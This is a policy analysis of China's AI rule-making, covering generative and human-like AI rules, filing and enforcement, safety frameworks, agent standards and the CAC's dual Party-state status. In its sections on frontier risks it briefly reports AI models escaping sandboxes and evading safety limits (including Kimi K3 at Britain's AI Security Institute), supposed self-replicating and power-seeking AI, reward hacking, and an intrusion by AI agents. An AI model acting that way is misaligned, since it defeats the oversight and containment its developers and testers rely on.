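*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: real-world events, the priorities of Xi and the Party, debate among experts and companies, and the bureaucracy. Proposals go back and forth between the layers, but most AI rules have followed roughly the same steps.

1. A public problem becomes a political one. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms decided what each user saw. Face-swap videos caught the public's attention in the same period. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), regulators took stopgap measures while policy analysts and technical organisations studied possible rules. In December 2020 the Central Committee issued the first Party document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.
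2. Scholars, journalists and companies argue over the content. Reports on the working conditions of food-delivery riders led the CAC to add protections for workers to its 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms. The technology company Tencent popularised the neutral term "deep synthesis" for deepfakes, and regulators adopted it.
3. The CAC writes a draft, often with experts from institutes under other ministries, and publishes it for comment, normally for 30 days.
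4. Other agencies co-sign the final version. This commits them to the rule and gives the CAC more means of enforcing it.
5. The agencies publish the final text, which takes effect some weeks or months later.
6. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, turns general duties into tests and technical specifications.
7. The CAC and its provincial offices enforce the rule through filings, inspections, campaigns and penalties.

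Writing in 2023, Sheehan saw no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules in detail. State media had not described him as directing them, and the texts lacked the uncompromising approach that usually marks his interventions. Sheehan concluded that Xi sets the direction and has the last word, while experts and officials do most of the drafting.

The time between draft and final text has ranged from three months to ten.

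| Rule | Draft | Final text | In force | Agencies signing the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | 4 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | 3 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 7 |
| Human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 5 |

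When a rule proves inadequate, Chinese regulators usually issue another to fill the gap. Companies then have to work out how the old and new rules fit together. Regulators accept this extra work for companies as a drawback of governing a fast-moving technology.

### The generative AI measures of 2023

The CAC finalised its deep synthesis rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rule technically covered most generated text, but the CAC had written it with deepfakes in mind. Visible labels help with fake videos but do much less about a general-purpose chatbot's answers. The rule also left out services that work offline. Officials therefore started work on a new rule that covered almost the same technology.

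The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. According to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, it approved a final version internally on 23 May. The agencies dated the text 10 July and released it on 13 July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three-month turnaround unusually quick.

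The law firm Zhong Lun set the two Chinese texts side by side. The main changes were these.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve data quality, including truth and accuracy |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
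| Research and internal use | No exemption stated | Exempt if the organisation offers no generative AI service to the public in China |
| Correcting bad output | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for the correction |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Only services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
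| Profiling users from their inputs | Banned | Ban removed |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension or termination of the service, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension |
| Issuing agencies | CAC | CAC and six others |

The change to the training data clause mattered most to developers. A large language model learns from text scraped from millions of websites, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. A false statement in the data would have put a company in breach of the draft, but a company complies with the final text if it makes a real effort to improve the data. Sun and Zeng describe this as a move from judging results to judging conduct.

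Under the research exemption, a laboratory can train a model of any size, and a company can use one internally, without coming under the 2023 measures, as long as neither offers the service to the Chinese public. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, attributes the exemption to public comments and says that it greatly reduced the compliance burden during development. The measures therefore do not apply to a dangerous model that stays inside a laboratory.

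The CAC dropped the three-month limit for correcting a model from the final text but kept the duty to correct it. The Chinese text tells providers to fix the problem by retraining the model or by other means. Some summaries leave this out. Sun and Zeng, for example, write that the final text merely requires providers to stop, remove and report illegal content.

Some clauses became stricter. Providers must report illegal content to the authorities and, during an inspection, give officials the technical and data support they need. The CAC can also have other bodies block a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules. The regulator had reason to want this power because sellers on the shopping site Taobao had offered ChatGPT logins soon after the chatbot's release.

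The six new signatories were the NDRC, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. Several exist partly to promote industry and research. The final text has new articles on innovation, shared computing power and public training data. Sun and Zeng expect the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, rather than the CAC, to oversee that work.

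Sun and Zeng say the changes "appear attributable" to feedback from Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, and from research institutes tied to the industry ministry and other authorities. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, published by the German think tank MERICS, reports that Chinese AI experts had called for major revisions to the training data clauses. MERICS ranks the measures among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. As a political reason for the changes, it points to China's competition in AI with the United States, which had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

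The two explanations support each other. Companies had a strong technical argument, and they made it when the leadership wanted Chinese models to catch up. It is hard to know whether the same objections would have succeeded in 2021, when Beijing was cracking down on its technology companies.

### The rules on human-like AI

In the second, more recent comparison, the CAC tightened some clauses and loosened others. The rules cover "anthropomorphic" services, which are chatbots that imitate a person and engage the user emotionally. Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.ai. The *AI Safety Governance Framework* listed dependence on such products as a risk in September 2025, and the CAC published draft rules on 27 December.

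In February 2026, while the CAC was revising the draft, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) predicted what would happen to two of the draft's clauses. The first required companies to get each user's separate consent before training on their conversations. Chinese standards let companies train on these conversations unless the user opted out, and the change would have hurt almost every Chinese developer. Singer and Sheehan called the clause a prime candidate for softening or removal.

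The CAC softened the consent requirement. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the final text requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information in the conversations. Another law firm's commentary, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* by 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), interprets the clause more broadly. It says data used to train human-like models requires separate consent, and warns that companies may have to replace their opt-out systems. Latham & Watkins' account is probably closer to the text, since it cites a specific article of the rules. Even the narrower requirement could be demanding, because people tell companion chatbots a good deal about their health and private lives.

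Singer and Sheehan's second prediction was that the CAC was unlikely to burden every general chatbot with the rules. The draft, as quoted in Han Kun's commentary, applied to any product that simulated human personality and interacted with people emotionally, which could describe nearly all of them. The final text covers only "ongoing" emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research where they involve no such interaction.

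The CAC also seems to have dropped the draft's unusual requirement that a human employee take over the conversation when a user clearly brought up self-harm. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had pointed out that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Latham & Watkins' summary of the final text lists calming messages, intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact, but no human takeover.

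The final rules strengthened protection for children but weakened it for elderly users. The draft would have allowed minors to use emotional companions with a guardian's permission. The final rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors, and require a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other human-like service. The draft also banned services from imitating an elderly user's relatives, but Latham & Watkins list no such ban in the final text, only guidance, warnings and prompt help.

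Several details of the draft did not change. Providers must still remind users of the time after two hours of continuous use. They must also submit a safety assessment when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, the same thresholds that Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026) reports for the draft.

Five agencies signed the final rules: the CAC, the NDRC, the industry and public security ministries, and the market regulator. MLex's *China sets rules for companionship AI, balances oversight with innovation* (2026) quotes the official description of the approach as "prudent and inclusive", nearly the same wording as the 2023 measures. The CAC made concessions on the clauses that affected the whole AI industry, but kept or tightened those that mainly burdened companion apps used by children.

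### Filing and testing before release

The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms created an algorithm registry, which later rules have reused. Developers report how they trained and deployed an algorithm, name the datasets and complete a security self-assessment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes a shortened version of each filing. Sheehan reports that some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app. In early meetings, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technology that company staff had to explain it with metaphors.

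*Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a generative AI provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and, separately, files the service with the provincial CAC. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model has the lighter duty of registering the app with the local office. Products already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

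In practice, "filing" works more like licensing than notification. In September 2023, less than a month after the generative AI measures took effect, Sun and Zeng noted reports that eleven companies had completed their filings and "received approval" to offer their services to the public.

The numbers have grown quickly since then. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives official figures of 446 new services filed in 2025 and 748 in total by the end of that year. Local regulators also registered 330 apps or functions in 2025, bringing total registrations to 435. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert puts the totals at 796 filed services and 481 registered apps by 28 February 2026. These figures count services, and one company may have several. They show that the system reaches a large part of the market and has not stopped companies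 from releasing products, but not how many applicants failed or gave up.

The tests focus on content. The 2023 measures require companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output including incitement to overthrow the state or split the country, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful false information. They also require steps against discrimination in training data and model design, but they give no method for checking a model. Several months after the measures came out, TC260 published a document that set out how to test training data and model outputs for illegal content.

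In the assessment for human-like services, providers must instead report how they process training data, how they recognise a user in crisis, and their users' ages and time spent on the service. They must also explain how they protect minors and the elderly, handle complaints and correct major safety problems. Provincial offices review the reports on paper each year and can inspect a provider on site if it has skipped an assessment.

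Standards now arrive sooner. When the rule on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, a mandatory national standard with the technical details took effect the same day. For human-like AI, TC260 invited proposals for a standard while the rule was still a draft. The hard part is defining when a conversation becomes emotional. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and TC260 member, proposed three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it shows a structured empathetic style. Under his proposal, an exchange that met two of them would fall under the rules. Such a definition determines much of what the rule does in practice, and a standards committee can set it without reopening the rule.

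### Enforcement

The CAC has the most control over a company before launch, because a provider that skips the filing is easy to identify. The rules on human-like AI extend this control to app stores, which must check a service's assessment and filing before listing it and must act against apps that break the rules.

Fines are a weak deterrent for large developers. For most serious violations of the human-like AI rules, they run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to US$15,000). They can reach 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The agencies can also suspend new registrations or order the provider to stop the service, which would cost a large developer far more. After a security incident, they can summon a company's legal representative for an interview. Other laws, such as the data protection law, carry their own penalties.

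The CAC also enforces its rules through campaigns that target chosen problems for a limited time. Lingua Sinica's *Laying Down the Law* (2025) describes the CAC's first annual report on internet law, in which the agency promised closer oversight of AI-generated content, recommendation algorithms and automated decisions in 2025. By the end of that year, the CAC was pursuing misuse such as impersonation with AI, according to the November and December bulletin of the law firm Bird & Bird, *China TMT*. The bulletin also records 73 newly filed generative AI services and 35 registrations.

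In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the campaign's targets as missing filings, weak security review, poor control of training data, missing labels and false or harmful AI-generated information. In June the CAC opened a platform where the public can report violations. The Legal 500 describes a shift from writing rules to supervising companies. It does not give the number of companies punished or products removed, so it is better evidence of the CAC's priorities than of how severely the CAC punishes violations. The inclusion of missing filings shows that some providers were still operating without the required filing almost three years after the generative AI measures took effect.

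Courts also put some pressure on AI companies. In a case over images of the Japanese character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from it and fails to take reasonable precautions. The Beijing Internet Court ruled against a companion app that had used a person's name and likeness without permission. In such cases, courts protect private rights and do not test whether a model is safe.

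Enforcement has been weakest where a clause set no specific test for compliance. The 2023 measures required providers to keep minors from becoming addicted to generative AI, but Singer and Sheehan found that neither details nor enforcement followed. The CAC returned to the subject only in the human-like AI rules, which require time reminders, age checks and a special mode for minors. A promise that Beijing wrote into a ministry rule in general terms could likewise have little effect until someone specified what companies had to do.

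### The AI law and the Cybersecurity Law

For a while, a comprehensive AI law that would outrank all these ministry rules seemed to be on its way. The State Council's 2023 legislative plan, which Morrison Foerster's *China* (2023) dates to 31 May, included preparing a draft. Chinese scholars expected the law to build on the existing rules and combine them into one statute, and Sheehan thought China would probably release such a law in the years ahead.

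The government has published no official draft of the single AI statute promised in 2023. The Legal 500 reports that the National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026, while some accounts say the bill has dropped out of the legislative plans. Both may be right, since "AI legislation" can mean something less specific than that statute.

Scholars have filled the gap with drafts that have no legal force. A draft from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would give a dedicated regulator clear responsibility for AI, which China now divides among several agencies. It would also set special duties for foundation models (large general models on which others build products) and require licences for high-risk activities. Scholars at China University of Political Science and Law proposed stronger governance of advanced systems and fuller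 rules on liability.

In 2025, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Article 20 requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical governance, risk prevention and security supervision. It does not set a priority between promoting AI and controlling it. The article creates no detailed duties for companies, but it gives ministries a basis in statute for later AI rules.

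Ministries have kept adding narrower rules. In spring 2026 ten agencies issued trial measures on ethics review, which require outside experts to examine certain high-risk projects. The measures apply to research and development, so laboratories are no longer entirely free of AI rules, despite the research exemption of 2023. In April the CAC also proposed a rule on digital humans, with comments due by 6 May, and the government has published policy on AI agents. The Legal 500 calls this the "small-incision" approach, in which each rule deals with one technology or use. This approach lets regulators move quickly and makes a single AI law less urgent.

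### How far outsiders can predict the rules

Anyone who reads Chinese can follow a CAC rule from the draft onwards. The CAC took comments for 30 days on both the generative AI draft and the human-like AI draft, and issued each final text within about four months of publishing the draft. The direction of the changes was also foreseeable. Singer and Sheehan correctly predicted the softer consent clause and the narrower scope by asking which provisions would damage China's competitiveness. Asking that question would also have identified the main changes of 2023.

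Timing above the level of a ministry rule and changes in what the leadership wants are both harder to predict. The long wait for an AI law is an example of the first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that Beijing had become harder to anticipate because it was growing more confident in its technology while economic growth was weakening, a combination not seen since 2017. Agencies can also change the usual order of steps, as the Ministry of Commerce did in October 2026 when it attached an immediate registration requirement to a draft on AI exports.

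A foreign government could therefore expect some warning if the CAC set out to revise a safeguard by the usual route, probably a public draft and a month for comments. It could be much less confident that the safeguard would survive, because the CAC can replace its own rule within months. Most of the clauses the CAC weakened in 2023 and 2026 had slowed the development of Chinese models, and a safeguard on frontier models would probably slow it too.

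## How far Chinese rules reach the severe risks of frontier models

China appears to have no binding AI rule that requires developers to test whether a model could break into computer networks, escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. It has official guidance on all three dangers, and it is drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If Beijing promised another government that it would control dangerous models, it would still have to write most of the domestic rules needed to carry out that promise.

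| Severe risk | Binding now | Guidance | In preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | Ethics review of certain high-risk research projects | AI Safety Governance Framework; 2026 opinions on agents | Mandatory standard for agent applications |
| Cyberattack | General laws against hacking, but no required test of a model's hacking ability | The same two documents | The same standard, which limits what agents may access and do |
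| Biological or chemical misuse | General laws on weapons and dangerous materials, but no required test of what a model can teach | The Framework | No mandatory standard known |

The content tests that public chatbots must pass before launch do not fill this gap, because they check for illegal output and do not measure what a model can do.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published its first framework for AI safety in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as flawed algorithms or bad training data, and those that come from its use. This first version already included loss of control among the risks. According to Outlook India, which draws on Reuters reporting, the committee could not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources,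 copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the joint work of much of China's AI policy community. The acknowledgments in Version 2.0 include government-linked technical institutes, research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The document covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. It also adds a third group of risks for AI's knock-on effects on society, including lower demand for labour.

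Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework goes further on severe risks than version 1.0. It says that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then begin to seek power. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control", under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages and have circuit breakers for extreme situations. It warns that terrorists might use AI to obtain nuclear, biological, chemical or missile knowledge, and advises developers to keep sensitive data in these fields out of training.

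Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It acknowledges that such models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer find its countermeasure unsatisfying because it only calls for better assessment of security flaws that spread from one model to others built on it. The advice on training data is more useful for open-weight models because developers can follow it before release, whereas a circuit breaker does little once someone else is running a copy on their own computers.

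The other main change was a way of grading risk, which according to Sheehan and Singer depends on how intelligent the system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. The grading remains general and leaves each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. The grading could matter a good deal for frontier models, because a grade based partly on intelligence could cover a powerful general model that has no obviously dangerous use, but it would change a developer's conduct only if a rule attached duties to the higher grades.

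The Framework has no legal force, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards four months after version 1.0, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by the autumn of 2025. Labelling is a long-standing concern of the CAC, however, and the advice on weapons and loss of control has moved more slowly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the Framework calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. But a Chinese standards body's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

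TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the drafters, again guided by the CAC, included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and one of the CAC's technical centres. They kept the structure and updated the risks and countermeasures. The Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo describes a new emphasis on agents, including risks such as excessive permissions, malicious instructions and stolen login credentials. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the document to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more authoritative than guidance from a standards committee.

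### The working group on AI safety

A new TC260 body, Working Group 9, is largely responsible for turning the Framework into standards. TC260 formally set it up at a meeting in Zhuhai that began on 31 March 2026. SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards, names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as the group's chair. The group's 89 members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. At its first meeting, the group discussed eight proposals for new standards and five standards already under development.

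The group met again in Shanghai six weeks later. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 participants from over 200 organisations attended, and that 16 proposed national standards were on the agenda. Sheehan thinks the group is likely to become central to how the Party and state deal with frontier risks. The choice of Zhou supports this view, because his laboratory helped write the 2025 framework for managing such risks.

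The work has got furthest in the group's two mandatory projects. One covers the human-like companion services that the CAC regulated in April, and the other covers agents. Both concern products that ordinary people use, and neither is a standard for measuring whether a frontier model can help a novice make a pathogen.

### The May 2026 opinions on agents

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, made agents a national issue in China. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the agent drew responses from cybersecurity authorities, state media and senior officials, and seemed likely to speed up existing work on agent standards. On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry (MIIT) jointly issued opinions on agents.

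In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an unnamed official said that agents' high autonomy and broad permissions create risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". The official also cited the government's target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) counts 19 uses that the agencies want to promote, so the Opinions are at least as much a plan for spreading agents as for restraining them.

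Press accounts make the opinions sound stricter than they are. A Reuters report, published in The Standard as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, says the opinions require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, that language appears in a passage on developing better tools, and Sinocism's translation of the passage agrees. "Loss of operational control" appears separately, in a list of security research problems that also includes data poisoning and privacy leaks. Neither passage sets a test, a deadline or a penalty.

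The agencies were more specific about who decides what. They want developers to distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission and those that an agent may make alone. They also want users to know about an agent's autonomous actions and keep the final say over them. Geopolitechs lists practical questions this raises, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete files or submit government forms by itself.

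The opinions also divide agents into tiers. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, regulators are to rely mostly on self-assessment and industry self-regulation. The tiers depend on where an agent is used and what effect it might have there, so an office assistant could fall into the lightest tier even if the frontier model behind it were very good at finding security flaws.

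"Loss of control" has no settled meaning in these documents. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese writing and described two senses: a system fails to follow its rules or human wishes, or people lose the ability to direct it. The opinions deal mostly with the first sense, such as an agent that deletes files without permission. The self-replicating, power-seeking AI in the Framework is an example of the second.

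Many Chinese experts doubt the second danger, according to Geopolitechs, because they think it assumes an agent with unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they argue, people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access or shut it down. This argument is reasonable as long as those limits hold, but in 2026 some did not. In August researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had bypassed a testing sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain it) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Outlook India reports that Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the incident.

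### The mandatory standard for agents

The mandatory standard is the most important project under way, because it would give the opinions legal force. The CAC proposed it, and the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile is leading the drafting. According to SESEC, the standard would cover an agent's identity, its permissions and use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, activity logs, monitoring and emergency shutdown. Manufacturers, developers and operators would have duties from design to maintenance.

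Some participants object that nobody has clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology is immature and that early binding rules could hinder innovation. The CAC gave way to similar objections when it rewrote its drafts on generative AI and companion chatbots. The clauses on human intervention and shutdown are most worth watching because they come closest to a duty to keep control of an AI system.

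The authorities had approved the project by the end of July 2026, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). In mid-September Reuters reported that drafting had begun and quoted Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, as saying that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. SESEC gives April 2027 as the expected approval date for the companion standard but gives no date for the one on agents.

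TC260 has moved faster with less binding documents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a Chinese standards body identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight standards. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* records a consultation from 29 July to 12 August on a practice guide for how agents interact. Another proposal before TC260 covers the data that agents handle and would require two people to verify some high-impact operations.

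Even a strict agent standard would probably not cover a developer that loses control of a new model during internal testing, unless the drafters extend it to systems that nobody has deployed yet. The standard is meant for agent applications on phones, computers and other devices or in the cloud.

### What senior officials have said

Chinese leaders began to speak more openly about loss of control of AI in 2026. Xi used the phrase in a July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but doubts that it shows concern about models with goals of their own. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which might suggest a worry about flaws in the models themselves. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*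 (2026) reports that the foreign ministry's spokesperson used the same two terms in September and called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control".

Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, the agency that writes most of China's AI rules, was more precise. On 1 September Wang called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety limits and attack real systems outside the test. Models had done these things that summer. According to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from the same month, the regulator also raised the risks of combining AI with biology.

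In an article that month, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security in all areas. According to ABC Color's summary, the risks he listed were false content, cyberattacks, data leaks, manipulation of public opinion, disinformation, autonomous weapons and unclear legal liability. Hacking is prominent, as are the Party's older worries about information, but the summary does not mention loss of human control over AI. If Chen sees American models as the threat, he may want better defences without wanting limits on Chinese models.

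### What developers test and disclose

Because the rules do not require tests for dangerous capabilities, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. In October 2026, for example, Concordia AI ran headlines about curbs on cyber offence for Moonshot's Kimi models, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

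Z.ai, another Chinese developer, presented GLM-5.3's hacking ability as a benefit to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the security flaws found included some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and released the model in stages, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. Its argument about defence has some support, because the model repository Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion by OpenAI's agents after more restricted American models had proved less useful.

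Independent tests give a less favourable picture. The state institute CAICT found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI, which also monitors frontier models itself, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Its survey of Chinese research papers found that researchers are paying more attention to power-seeking and to chemical or biological misuse. But a regulator can't learn from these papers whether a company tested a given model before release.

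### Severe risks or content first

One reading of this evidence is that severe risk is becoming part of official policy in China. Hong Yanqing, the TC260 member, wrote that version 2.0 of the Framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Since then Xi has mentioned loss of control in public, the CAC has named specific dangerous behaviour by frontier models, and a mandatory standard has gone from proposal to approved project within months. National plans for AI standards already mentioned frontier risks in early 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, so this is more than a response to American warnings in the autumn of 2026.

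The other reading is that content control still comes first. Sheehan and Singer wrote that it had been the core driver of China's binding AI rules up to late 2025, and they did not expect that to change. CAICT acknowledged that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs describes the opinions on AI agents as a policy of deploying first and governing along the way.

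The second reading describes the present law better. A company breaks a binding rule if it lets its chatbot produce banned political content, but only goes against advice if it never checks its model for biological misuse. The first reading describes how the rules are changing, at least for agents and cyberattacks, where officials can point to recent incidents and to Chinese systems at risk. Regulators have done much less work on biological misuse, so a Chinese promise to test for it would have the least support from domestic rules and institutions.

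The final agent standard will be the next real evidence. If it keeps human intervention and emergency shutdown as requirements that inspectors can test, Beijing will have accepted some burden on industry for the sake of control. A grading standard that tied duties to a model's abilities and applied them before release would be stronger evidence.

In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. If the CAC held back a leading Chinese model today because the model had failed a test for hacking or biological misuse, that single decision would also be strong evidence that its priorities go beyond content.

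## Decisions made by Party bodies outside the published rules

Because Party commissions can direct regulators internally, Beijing could hold back a frontier model, or lift a restriction on one, without publishing a rule. In two large technology cases, involving the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2021 and the AI start-up Manus in 2026, regulators intervened even though their authority under the written law was doubtful. In both cases, a body with legal powers issued the final order and said it was applying the law. The Party did not openly break a published rule, but officials stretched the existing rules and, in DiDi's case, rewrote them afterwards.

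### One institution, two nameplates

Xi has emphasised that the Party's activities and internal regulations must conform to the state constitution and the law, according to Brookings' *The Chinese Communist Party's Experiment with Transparency*. In *Party Leadership and Rule of Law in the Xi Jinping Era*, the legal scholar Jamie Horsley (2019) describes a system that is "dual" in practice, in which an increasingly sophisticated body of law generally protects most people, but the Party deals outside the law with those it considers a danger. According to Brookings' summary of the study, Horsley concludes that this conditional attitude to the law makes China's legal commitments uncertain at home and abroad.

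An AI company normally deals with the protected side of this system. But its main regulator, the CAC, is not purely a state agency, as Horsley explained in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The agency began in 2011 as a State Council office set up to clean up the internet. In 2014 the leadership merged it with the office of a new Party group on cybersecurity. In March 2018 the State Council described the result as "a single institution with two nameplates", the CAC and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and placed it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee.

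The same organisation can therefore issue a regulation under its state name and carry out a Party decision under its Party name. National laws give it wide powers over cybersecurity, data and personal information. But it is not clearly an administrative agency, so the duties that bind such agencies do not clearly bind the CAC. In 2022 Horsley found these gaps:

- The CAC did not publish its budget, its internal structure or the document that normally defines an agency's duties and staffing.
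- It published no annual report on open government information and gave the public no channel on its website for requesting documents.
- It did not publish a yearly agenda of planned rules, as many regulators do.
- On its website, people who objected to its conduct could only write to the director or complain of a breach of Party discipline.

Courts have not settled whether anyone can sue the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In 2019 a court held that the CAC's counterpart in Harbin was not an administrative body that people could sue. A year later, the Shanghai office defended a lawsuit over a request for information and apparently did not dispute that it could be sued. Horsley found no case against the central CAC, and no one can appeal the CAC's data security reviews.

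Party documents are even more protected from disclosure. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court held that the disclosure rules generally don't cover information produced by Party organisations or Party documents issued jointly with the government. The State Council later said that merged Party-government bodies should, in principle, count as administrative agencies when they perform legal functions in their own name. Some of these bodies publish disclosure reports on that basis, but the CAC did not in 2022. By then, nobody had publicly reported any meeting of the commission above the CAC.

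State Council regulations on network data, which were only a CAC draft when Horsley wrote, took effect on 1 January 2025 and gave part of this field a firmer legal basis. The CAC's 2025 report on internet law is not the disclosure report that administrative agencies are required to issue. Horsley also wondered whether rules issued by the CAC alone counted as departmental rules. This matters less for AI, because ordinary ministries have co-signed the main AI rules. The CAC still has a double identity, since the State Council appoints its deputy directors and the Party lists it as one of its own offices.

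An AI safeguard that China has committed to could lapse without any public act. If the commission told the CAC to stop applying a test to certain models, it is unclear whether either body would have to publish the instruction. A company that objected would have no obvious court to turn to, and a foreign government might not find out.

### DiDi

DiDi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised US$4.4 billion. DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022) notes that the company had reportedly ignored official warnings to delay the listing. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened its first cybersecurity review, citing unspecified risks to data and national security. It barred DiDi from registering new users during the review and then ordered app stores to remove the company's apps for illegally collecting personal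 information.

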